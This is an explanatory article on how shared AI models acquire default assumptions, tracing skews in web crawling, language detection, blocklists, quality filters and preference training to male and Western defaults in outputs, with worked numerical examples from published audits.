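# Default assumptions in shared AI platforms: where they come from and whether they lead to unequal treatment of users

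## What a default is and how one model comes to serve everyone

A default is whatever an AI system does or assumes when a request leaves a point open. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a story about a surgeon without mentioning the surgeon's sex, or for help wording a complaint to a landlord without mentioning a country. The answer needs those details, so the system supplies them, often by making the surgeon a man or assuming a Western setting. A handful of general AI models now answer hundreds of millions of people, through their makers' own chatbots and through products that other companies build on the models. One model's habit can appear in all of these products and reach far more people than a single human writer's would. There is much weaker evidence that such habits leave some groups of people worse off than that the habits exist.

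### From collected text to a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, divides the development of a general AI system into stages. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry them out. Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and use automatic rules or classifiers, called quality filters, to decide which pages to keep.

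Pretraining comes next. At this point, a model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The procedure repeats this on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues a text roughly as similar texts usually continue but has not yet been trained to answer people.

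Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer (or, in mathematics and code, outputs that pass a check) and makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The model also learns what the people who write the examples and rate the outputs consider a good answer.

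Most people can't use a model on its own. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. One of these parts is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a provider or product puts before every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages, added by OpenAI, from developer messages, added by whoever built the application. Users typically see neither and may not know that they exist. Products can also add a memory of earlier chats, or a box where users describe themselves.

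A platform is a model together with the instructions, settings and interface through which people reach it. Companies share models mostly because of cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so a shop that wants a customer service chatbot will usually run it on another company's model.

### Telling a default from a stereotype, an error or a policy

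Every system needs defaults because prompts leave out details that the output must include, such as the characters in a story or the units in a recipe. The system could ask the user or vary its choice between answers, but often it simply picks. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how well this works, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The researchers left some requirements out of the prompt and used automated checks to see whether the outputs still met them. Models often guessed correctly but did so inconsistently, and their performance was more likely to get worse after a model update on unstated requirements than on stated ones.

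Defaults are easy to confuse with stereotypes. A stereotype ties a group to a role or trait (nurses are women, doctors are men), so it needs a cue. A default is what a model assumes when the cue is weak or missing. *ProText* (2026), a test of how models assign gender in long texts, found both. When the text gave no gender, models added "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor, in line with the stereotypes. They also leaned toward "he" for neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", which suggests a male default.

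*EuroGEST* (2025), which tests models in many European languages, separates a model's default preference for masculine forms from the effect of stereotypes by subtracting the default rate. Suppose a model's default masculine rate in a given language is 60%, meaning it picks the masculine form that often across sentences on all topics. If the rate drops to 45% for sentences about being neat, the stereotype that women are neat accounts for the 15-percentage-point difference. Someone who looked only at the 45% might mistake it for near-balance and miss both effects.

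Sometimes a model's default overrides both stereotype and statistics. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four models that take both images and text on pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. About 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women, yet the models answered "man" for 88–97% of the hairdresser images. They did not mostly answer "woman" for any mostly male occupation in the study.

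A model can have a default without getting any facts wrong. A story about a male cook contains no false statement, even if the model makes the cook male every time. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which compared eight models' answers about who does a given task with the people they put in that role in stories and other media. On 15 of 22 tasks, the stories shifted toward men. The other seven were mainly roles that the models already gave almost entirely to men when asked directly, which left little room for a further shift. For cooking, two of the models nearly always named women when asked but mostly wrote men in stories. Correcting such a model's knowledge would not change its default, because the model already gives the right answer when asked.

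Defaults are harder to separate from deliberate policy, because companies write some of them down. OpenAI decides many in advance, such as whether to include an explanation when a user asks only for code, and concedes in the *Model Spec* that its choices won't suit all users and contexts. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes these defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and distinguishes them from hard rules, which users cannot override. In *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document from Anthropic, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model to work out "background desiderata", the standards a user holds without thinking to state them, such as not wanting a program rewritten in a different coding language.

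But neither company claims that its models do only what the documents describe. OpenAI acknowledges that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and says it publishes its rules partly so that outsiders can tell a bug from a feature. A tendency to make hairdressers male looks like a bug. Most of the defaults that worry researchers are similarly unplanned, so nobody weighed them up before release.

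### Masculine defaults and WEIRD samples

The idea that a default can disadvantage people without anyone treating them differently is older than chatbots. In *Masculine Defaults*, the psychologists Cheryan and Markus (2020) tried to explain why so few women stay in some fields even after employers make hiring fairer. They argued that a workplace culture may value, reward or treat as normal the traits and behaviour associated with the male gender role. Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*, break this definition into three checkable parts: a cultural context, a masculine trait or behaviour, and a reward for it (or at least its acceptance as standard).

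In the computer science department at Harvey Mudd, a small science college in California, for example, students gained standing from having programmed before college, which is more common among men. Experienced students dominated discussion and intimidated the rest. The college split the introductory course by experience, taught staff to redirect students who showed off, and sent women to a conference for women in computing. Women's share of its computer science degrees rose from 10% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. Because the college made these changes together, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

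Cheryan and Markus contrast masculine defaults with differential treatment, such as colleagues interrupting women more than men. A manager could even things out by interrupting men just as often. Everyone would then be treated the same, but interrupting would have become the normal way to talk, which tends to suit men better. They compare masculine defaults to a building with stairs and no ramp, which everyone is allowed to enter but some people can't.

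Much of the research behind the concept of masculine defaults concerns middle- and upper-class White Americans, and what counts as masculine varies across cultures (in Korea, the male role is the more communal one). Men and women also overlap a great deal on most traits. Work on AI has broadened the term. Cheryan and Markus use it for the privileging of masculinity, which they distinguish from the privileging of men, whereas Teleki and colleagues also count the generic "he" as a masculine default. The term now covers both assuming that a hairdresser is male and rewarding a masculine speaking style, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

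Cheryan and Markus extend the argument to race, nationality and class. American schools, for instance, tend to reward working alone and speaking up, which fits some pupils' upbringing better than others'. A Western default treats North American or Western European values, customs or settings as the standard case. The usual shorthand for it is WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), a term Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced in *The weirdest people in the world?* to criticize research in psychology. They cited a count of studies in leading journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Researchers then reported the results as facts about people in general.

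This matters because these subjects are often atypical. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparisons across societies and found that they were often outliers, even in basic traits such as how strongly a visual illusion affects them. The reviewers still expected humans to share many traits, but argued that nobody could identify those traits from such a narrow sample. The five WEIRD conditions also don't always occur together. Japan, for example, meets all of them except being Western.

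### The person who asks and the person described

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, gives the example of a user named Lakisha who asks a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily. The letter could harm Emily by underselling her because she is a woman. It could also harm Lakisha if it is clumsier than the letter a user called Greg would have got. The study calls fairness toward the user first-person fairness. Most earlier research dealt with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or judges, as in loan approval or the screening of job applications.

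The hairdresser experiment also concerns the people described rather than the users. So does a test by Bano and Zowghi (2026), who had two AI models generate 300 candidate profiles for software jobs and then recommend the best. Both models favoured men. This gives a woman applying for such a job good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a woman using the same model to write code would get worse code. The two kinds of harm can occur together when someone asks for help with her own CV, because she is both the user and the person described.

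Users are treated unequally when groups differ in the accuracy, content or quality of the answers they get, or in the effort needed to get them. One group's answers might contain more mistakes, or the advice might differ. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Mary and John send the same question, and the chatbot suggests nursing to her and medicine to him. The text might also be plainer or poorer for some users. One group might have to add details and corrections that others can skip, and adding detail can make answers worse. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that results suffered when a single prompt spelled out every requirement. Not every difference is harmful, though. Simpler language helps some readers, and a user may like a story whose hero resembles her.

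Such gaps can arise from differential treatment or from a default. In differential treatment, a system reacts to an identity cue, meaning anything in the conversation that may signal the user's group, such as a name, a dialect or an outright statement. Researchers can look for this by sending the same request under different names and comparing the replies. With a default, the system gives everyone the same answer, which may suit some users better than others. Swapping names would not reveal this gap, however badly the answer fits some users.

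### One wedding toast, from data to answer

The following case and its numbers are invented. A woman in Lahore types, in English, "Write a toast for my cousin's wedding." She doesn't name a country or a religion.

Suppose a model's filtered pretraining data includes thousands of wedding speeches, mostly from American and British sites, and seven in ten of them mention champagne. When the base model continues a page headed "Wedding toast", it might mention champagne about seven times in ten. In post-training, raters compare pairs of toasts and prefer the warm, funny ones. If those happen to mention champagne, the share rises, perhaps to nine in ten. If the raters prefer toasts that would work at any wedding, it falls. Because the system prompt calls for direct answers and no needless questions, the assistant is less likely to ask where the wedding is. A product that has stored the user's city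 might still produce a suitable toast. A wedding-planning app that runs on the same model without that information would probably return much the same toast as before.

She gets a best man's speech that invites the guests to raise their champagne, but her family's celebration lasts several days and has no alcohol. She can fix this with a second message, which takes her half a minute and which a user in Ohio wouldn't have had to send. That hardly matters for one toast, but the time would add up if this happened with most of her requests. The mismatch would be more serious where she couldn't spot it, such as in an answer about tenancy law.

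### Four claims in a chain

Bano and Zowghi argue that bias in AI comes from human decisions all along the line, from what data to collect to how a company responds to complaints. In their review of reported AI incidents, almost half involved a problem of diversity or inclusion, and the causes lay at different points in development and use. (Reported incidents are a poor guide to how often such things happen overall.) The charge that shared platforms serve some users worse has the same stretched-out shape. It needs four claims to hold, and any of them could fail while the ones before it stand:

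1. The training data are skewed. Some groups and places supply, or feature in, far more of the text than others.
2. Training turns the skew into a default. It doesn't have to, since post-training might weaken a lean in the data as well as harden it.
3. Shared platforms spread the default. The fear is that many products will fail the same people, which researchers call outcome homogenization, though each product's own instructions could also change the habit.
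4. Some users get worse service because of it. This takes evidence about the people asking, and a reason to blame the default for the gap and not, for example, a model's weaker grasp of their language.

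## Whose writing the training data holds

The claim about skewed training data is the easiest of the four to check because some of the text collections used in pretraining, called corpora, are public. Most public corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied pages from the open web since 2008 and gives the copies away. According to a Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of that archive. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

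Developers remove duplicates, filter for quality, detect each page's language, drop pages that contain banned words, and mix the remaining pages with other sources such as books and Wikipedia. The order varies, and some developers skip steps. Each step involves an assumption about which text is worth keeping, and some people's writing fits those assumptions better than others'.

### What the crawler reaches

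A crawler is a program that moves from page to page by following links. It can't copy the whole web, so Common Crawl ranks sites on the assumption that well-connected ones matter most. The ranking is based partly on harmonic centrality, which measures how close a site is to all the others in the network of links. Every other site adds to a site's score one divided by the number of links on the shortest path from that other site to the one being scored. A national newspaper that thousands of sites link to directly therefore scores higher than a village clinic that only the local council links to.

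Site owners can also turn crawlers away, sometimes by accident. Burns (2025), in *From SEO to AIO*, gives the example of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, whose site ran behind the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's default settings blocked AI crawlers, apparently without the hospital realising. (Burns works for Common Crawl, which has an interest in persuading sites to let its crawler in.)

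Burns's *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) reports that about 41% of the crawl was in English in mid-2026. Whether English is overrepresented depends on its share of the web, and estimates of that share differ. W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys websites, found English on 49.7% of sites in June, followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts English at about 20% of the web and Chinese at 19%, partly because it counts every language version of a multilingual site. If the lower estimate is right, English is about twice as common in the crawl as on the web.

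Some widely spoken languages barely appear in the crawled pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tally of the August 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages, although about 65 million people speak it as their first language. Amharic, with about 35 million first-language speakers, accounts for 0.0046%.

A web page's country of origin is harder to identify than its language. Web-address endings such as .fr and .br give a rough idea. In Common Crawl's figures for 2026, European endings account for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6% (up from 0.03% in 2009). But 45% of pages are on .com or .net sites, and those endings belong to no country. North American endings account for 1.6%, so the method clearly misses most American sites, and it probably misses many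 African and Asian ones too.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google built from a single 2019 web crawl, and traced 51.3% of a sample of its pages to servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Since many websites rent space on servers abroad, these figures probably understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote. But foreign hosting could explain the whole gap only if almost all of their writing were on servers abroad.

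### Which pages count as English

A language detector gives each page a probability of being in English, and the developer discards pages that score below a chosen minimum. In well-known corpora, this minimum has ranged from 0.50 to 0.99, the value used for C4. This step assumes that each page is in one language and that its English resembles the English the detector was trained on.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used that page to work out the owner's interests, location and, for individuals, occupation. They then ran ten common filters on another page from each site to see whose pages failed. With one English-language detector, pages linked to Eastern Asia were 2.4 times as likely to fall below the cutoff as pages linked to Northern Europe. This is partly because many of the Eastern Asian sites sold equipment,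 and product pages score badly wherever they come from. But Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

When Lucy and colleagues read the paragraphs that the detectors classed as non-English, some were in English but contained many names of products, people or places. Others were in another language, often because the page gave the same text in two languages. The study may understate the problem because every page in it had already passed a looser English test.

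Detectors still make such mistakes. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test of 109 languages, includes an English citation of an article about how Nigeria's 36 states got their names. An existing detector labelled the citation Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana.

### Duplicates, untidy pages and banned words

Developers remove duplicate pages because a second copy should teach a model little that the first didn't. This is probably the least contentious step, though none of the audits described here measured whose pages it removes.

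Other rules are based on the assumption that good text looks like ordinary prose. C4's makers dropped any line without closing punctuation and any page with fewer than five sentences. Lucy and colleagues tested similar rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. The rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites but only 19% from law sites. Illustrators lost 38% of their pages and psychotherapists 17%, perhaps because illustrators' pages have more pictures and less text. Losses varied much less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. The rules removed slightly more of organisations' pages than of individuals' (28.3% against 25.9%), and nearly all the other filters also removed more from organisations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors.

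Blocklists are cruder because they remove any page that contains a listed word, however the word is used. The list behind C4 was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs that some groups have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues recovered the removed pages and sorted a sample of 100,000 by topic. Only 31% fell into mainly sexual topics, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. They also used a classifier to guess each page's dialect. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

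Those dialect labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on C4 and asked native speakers of African American English to check a sample. The checkers found features of the dialect in 45% of texts that the classifier had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in it, but in only 23% of those it had given a probability above 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. So nobody knows exactly how much African American writing C4 lost. It is more certain that the blocklist made such writing rarer, because Deas and colleagues also used a tool that detects grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running". All of the features it tracks became rarer after the blocklist was applied.

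In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same word list on a 2024 crawl. They ran four filters, including this C4 list, over sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 list accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). A list limited to racist and misogynist slurs showed a small gap in the opposite direction, so the gap depends heavily on which words a developer bans.

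Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove the flagged text, and the students would have kept 88.5% of it. This figure comes from only 500 sentences, which the researchers had chosen to include many on which the automatic systems disagreed.

### How a quality filter works

A quality filter usually scores a page by how closely it resembles texts that the developer has labelled as good. The best-studied example is the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. They used Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that had done well on Reddit as good examples, and random pages from Common Crawl for contrast.

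Training gives each word or short phrase a weight, which is positive if it suggests one of the good examples and negative if it suggests an ordinary web page. To score a new page, the filter adds up the weights of the words and phrases in it, without any check on whether the page is accurate or well argued. It converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

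The developer then picks a cutoff, which can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In an invented example, a filter scores 10,000 pages from city newspapers and 10,000 from rural newspapers on a scale from 0 to 100. The city pages average 50 and the rural pages 45. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, meaning that about two-thirds of pages lie within 10 points of the group's average. The groups overlap so much that you couldn't reliably guess where a page came from based on its score.

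| Cutoff | City pages kept | Rural pages kept | City pages per rural page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8,413 | 6,915 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 3,085 | 1.6 |
| 65 | 668 | 228 | 2.9 |

A cutoff of 65 keeps nearly three city pages for every rural one, even though the groups' average scores differ by only five points. Few pages in either group score that high, and the five-point gap has a larger effect on this ratio as the cutoff rises.

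Developers sometimes discard nearly all of the web text they collect. Dodge and colleagues report that filtering and duplicate removal cut GPT-3's crawl data from 45 terabytes, compressed, to 570 gigabytes, about 1.3% of the original size. OpenAI sampled pages according to their filter scores, so some low-scoring pages got through. The developers of LLaMA and several other models used fixed cutoffs instead.

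### Whose writing scores well

Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 American high school newspapers, and compared the schools' average scores with data on the schools and their areas. Larger schools and those in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A one-percentage-point rise in the average score was associated with either a doubling of local home values or a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Gaps this small could matter if the filter's cutoff were strict, but would hardly matter if it were lenient.

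Subject matter made far more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, while pieces written in the first or second person scored five points lower. The scores also had little to do with quality in the ordinary sense. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning plays and poems tended to score lower than fan fiction.

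The choice of good examples explains much of this. In an open copy of the Reddit collection, 1% of websites supply 75% of the pages, and the most common sources include the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male. Wikipedia's editors are also mostly men, which affects who gets an article and what it says. In web text generally, the word "person" appears in contexts more similar to those of "man" than to those of "woman".

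Lucy and colleagues compared quality filters trained on different examples of good writing. Their copy of GPT-3's filter put 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth of all pages. A filter trained only on Reddit links put 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth, while one trained on Wikipedia put about a third of sopranos' pages there. These filters seem to give higher scores to certain subjects, which disadvantages people whose work or interests lie elsewhere. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower overall, but Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth.

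Quality filters are an unlikely source of any surplus of text about men in the training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared mentions of men and women from Western and post-colonial countries and found that the filters removed mentions of men the most. Removal of abusive text doesn't explain this result, because the filters left most toxic text in place. The comparison covered mentions, so it doesn't show who wrote the pages.

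Newer evidence on dialect mostly confirms the older findings. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American English. By a classifier's count, African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the general corpora they examined, with the highest share in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, whose makers kept only highly educational pages.

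The surviving texts didn't always reflect how people speak, either. Some were hip hop lyrics, and some came from companies' social media accounts. The native speakers judged that more than a quarter of the C4 texts they rated might be unsuitable for a model to imitate, although they rarely agreed on which ones.

### Mixing the sources

Finally, developers decide how much of each source to use in training. Dodge and colleagues give the mix for GPT-3 as 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 16% books and 3% English Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). The developers gave the Reddit-linked pages and Wikipedia far more weight than their size alone would have given them, on the assumption that trusted sources are worth repeating in training.

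The same preferences can therefore enter the training data twice. OpenAI used Reddit links, books and Wikipedia as examples of good writing when it filtered the crawl, and then added more text from all three. Articles by a journalist at a large British newspaper had a good chance of getting in by both routes, while posts by someone who wrote only on a small local forum could get in only through the filter.

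### What outsiders can't see

C4 dates from 2019 and GPT-3 from 2020, so the older audits describe past practice. The newer ones cover more recent material but still rely on open corpora or on filters that anyone can run. Most of them also test filters one at a time, whereas developers apply several in a row. A second filter adds little to the loss if it removes the same pages as the first, but the losses add up if it removes different pages from the same group. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened in a closed model, because the company doesn't publish its filters, its cutoffs or the weight it gave each source. They also can't tell how far later training on human ratings offset a skew in the text.

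The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for the summary. For text gathered by crawling, companies must name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small firms. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that they can say less about data they have licensed. A list of domains could show that a model's makers used Nigerian newspapers, but not how many of those newspapers' pages were then filtered out.

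The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. In early 2026, more than six months after the template appeared, none of the major providers had published a summary, although many had released updated models. The Commission had also given no guidance on how to judge whether a summary was detailed enough. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), from researchers at Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, proposes a way to judge this.

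The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

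## How a skew in the data becomes a fixed habit

Suppose 60% of the surgeons in a model's training stories are men. If the model matched its data, about 60% of the surgeons in the stories it writes would also be men. But it might make nearly all of them men, or most of them women, because the split also depends on how the system picks its words and on the training after pretraining.

### Picking the next word

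A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a separate procedure then picks one. Suppose a story begins "The surgeon took off", and the only plausible next words are "his", at 60%, and "her", at 40%. The rest of the story has to agree with that pronoun, so this one pick settles the surgeon's sex. If the procedure draws at random in those proportions, about 60 of every 100 stories will have a male surgeon. If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will, even if the probability of "his" is only 51%.

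Developers can choose something in between with a setting called the temperature, T. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves a 60/40 split unchanged, 0.5 turns it into 69/31, and 0.2 turns it into 88/12.

The effect isn't always this strong in real models. *How far can bias go?* (2024) traced the link between gender and occupation from Dolma, a public training corpus, to the open model OLMo 7B. The base model's bias stayed steady across different methods of picking words, but the bias of the instruction-following versions varied with the settings.

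### Why ratings sharpen a split

Temperature acts only when the model answers, and a developer can change it at any time. Training on ratings changes the model's own probabilities.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters push models toward familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. To check whether this affects ratings, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored answers for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used two base models to calculate how probable each answer was. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, where zero would mean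 no preference. However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so some of the more probable ones may have been rated more helpful because they were clearer.

The effect on the trained model follows from a short derivation. Developers typically use the ratings to build a reward model, which predicts how highly a rater would score an answer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and q(y) the probability after training. The training looks for the q that maximises

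average reward − β × (distance of q from p)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the trained model's answers, and β sets how much drifting costs. This problem has a known solution, in which r(y) is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to":

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Zhang and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true usefulness, u(y), and a bonus for familiarity, α log p(y). They also allow for noise, which cancels out here. Since e^(α log p(y)/β) is the same as p(y)^(α/β), the solution becomes

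q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β)

If all the answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for each and drops out, leaving q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β. If raters favour familiar text even slightly, γ is above 1, and more likely answers gain probability relative to less likely ones.

For the surgeon, γ = 2 means squaring both probabilities, which gives 0.36 and 0.16, so the male share is 0.36/0.52, or 69%. At γ = 5 the values are about 0.078 and 0.010, and the male share is 88%.

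| Split before training | After, γ = 2 | After, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 60/40 | 69/31 | 88/12 |
| 75/25 | 90/10 | 99.6/0.4 |

This is the same arithmetic as lowering the temperature, and the two effects multiply. A model with γ = 2 running at a temperature of 0.5 would turn a 60/40 split into about 84/16. Sharpening can go much further in practice. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a joke about cars five times, they got the same joke about a flat tyre each time.

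### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that the competing answers are equally useful, which is plausible for a surgeon's sex in a story but not for a question with one right answer. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and that the answers raters find familiar are the ones to which the starting model gives high probability.

That last assumption is the shakiest for defaults, because Zhang and colleagues measured the preference over whole answers. Someone comparing two stories about surgeons mostly reacts to plot and style. If raters' taste for the familiar concerns only style, the split between "his" and "her" might not sharpen at all. Putting 0.57 into the formula also wouldn't give γ for a commercial model. The researchers estimated α from per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and β varies with the developer's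 choices.

Besides familiarity, another possible cause is the training objective itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that, in common settings, a narrow range of answers can best satisfy the objective. One such setting is a small β, which magnifies any difference in reward. Suppose two answers start at 50/50 and one earns 0.1 more reward, perhaps because a slight majority of raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, the favoured answer rises to 73%, and with β at 0.02, it rises to 99%. At that point, the raters who preferred the other answer have almost no influence on what the model writes.

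Training on example answers, which usually comes before training on ratings, can make a model's answers more or less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the data they should match, and that this training can correct both too much and too little variety.

### Who gives the feedback

The feedback often doesn't come from people. Of the four 2023 chat models that Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) examined in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human preferences. The other three relied on GPT-4's judgements. OpenAI had reported that the raters for its earlier InstructGPT model were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but most makers of human preference datasets since then had not published comparable details about their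 raters.

Models also write many of the example answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, a newer open model, by measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. One version learned from reasoning examples written by just two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety. Another was trained further on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some variety but still left it 38% below the base model. After training on preferences and checkable tasks, both versions had lost about two-thirds. Some of that narrowing was useful, since an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The figures don't measure which answers survive, so they can't show whether the stories became more male.

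Several training sets also include ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. If men use chatbots more, such collections may contain more of what men ask for. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combines a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with records of desktop browsing. In the survey, women were less likely than men to have ever used AI or to use it regularly. The browsing records showed no statistically significant gap between men and women in having ever used it, but among users, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%.

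If equal numbers of men and women used AI and browsed for equally long, men would account for 61% of the time spent on AI. That would skew the feedback only if people gave feedback in proportion to the time they spent on AI, which the study didn't measure. We also don't know whether men and women would rate a story about a surgeon differently.

Ryan and colleagues also tested how post-training had changed models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so their results describe an earlier generation of models. In one test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English and had to guess the secret word. The base models got only 5% to 8% right, with little difference between the groups. Training on example answers improved one Mistral model by 29 percentage points on the American transcripts, 20 on the Nigerian ones and 15 on the Indian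 ones. Post-training helped all three groups, but it widened the gap between dialects from about one point to as much as 17 in the models tested.

The models' answers to opinion questions also shifted. On 245 survey questions, the base version of Llama 2's answers agreed with American opinion only 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanian opinion. For the chat version, the difference was 4.5 points. The models' answers also moved toward American opinion relative to Chinese and Nigerian opinion, but not significantly relative to German or Australian opinion.

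Models often improved in other languages, although their developers meant to build English assistants. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, probably because some of the supposedly English training data was in other languages, including about 13% of the examples for the model Tülu 2. Only 71 of Tülu 2's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and it got worse at answering questions in that language. Ryan and colleagues compared models that others had already released, so they couldn't change one factor at a time to confirm such explanations.

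One result from Ryan and colleagues suggests that a model doesn't simply absorb whatever its raters prefer. They had the reward model for Starling, one of the chat models, score different countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched how favourably American adults viewed those countries in a 2023 poll (the correlation was 0.85, where 1 means the same order). But Starling's own answers didn't follow that ranking and stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral. The researchers suggest that a reward model has little effect on questions that don't come up in training.

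### From captions to pictures

Image models allow a more direct test of the link between data and output because some of their training data is public. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. The software classed 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or appeared in mixed groups.

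The researchers then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated how often images with each word in the caption showed women. They compared this share with the gender lean of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, and of the pictures Stable Diffusion generated for the same word. In a linear fit, the share of women predicted 57% to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP, depending on the test images, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion.

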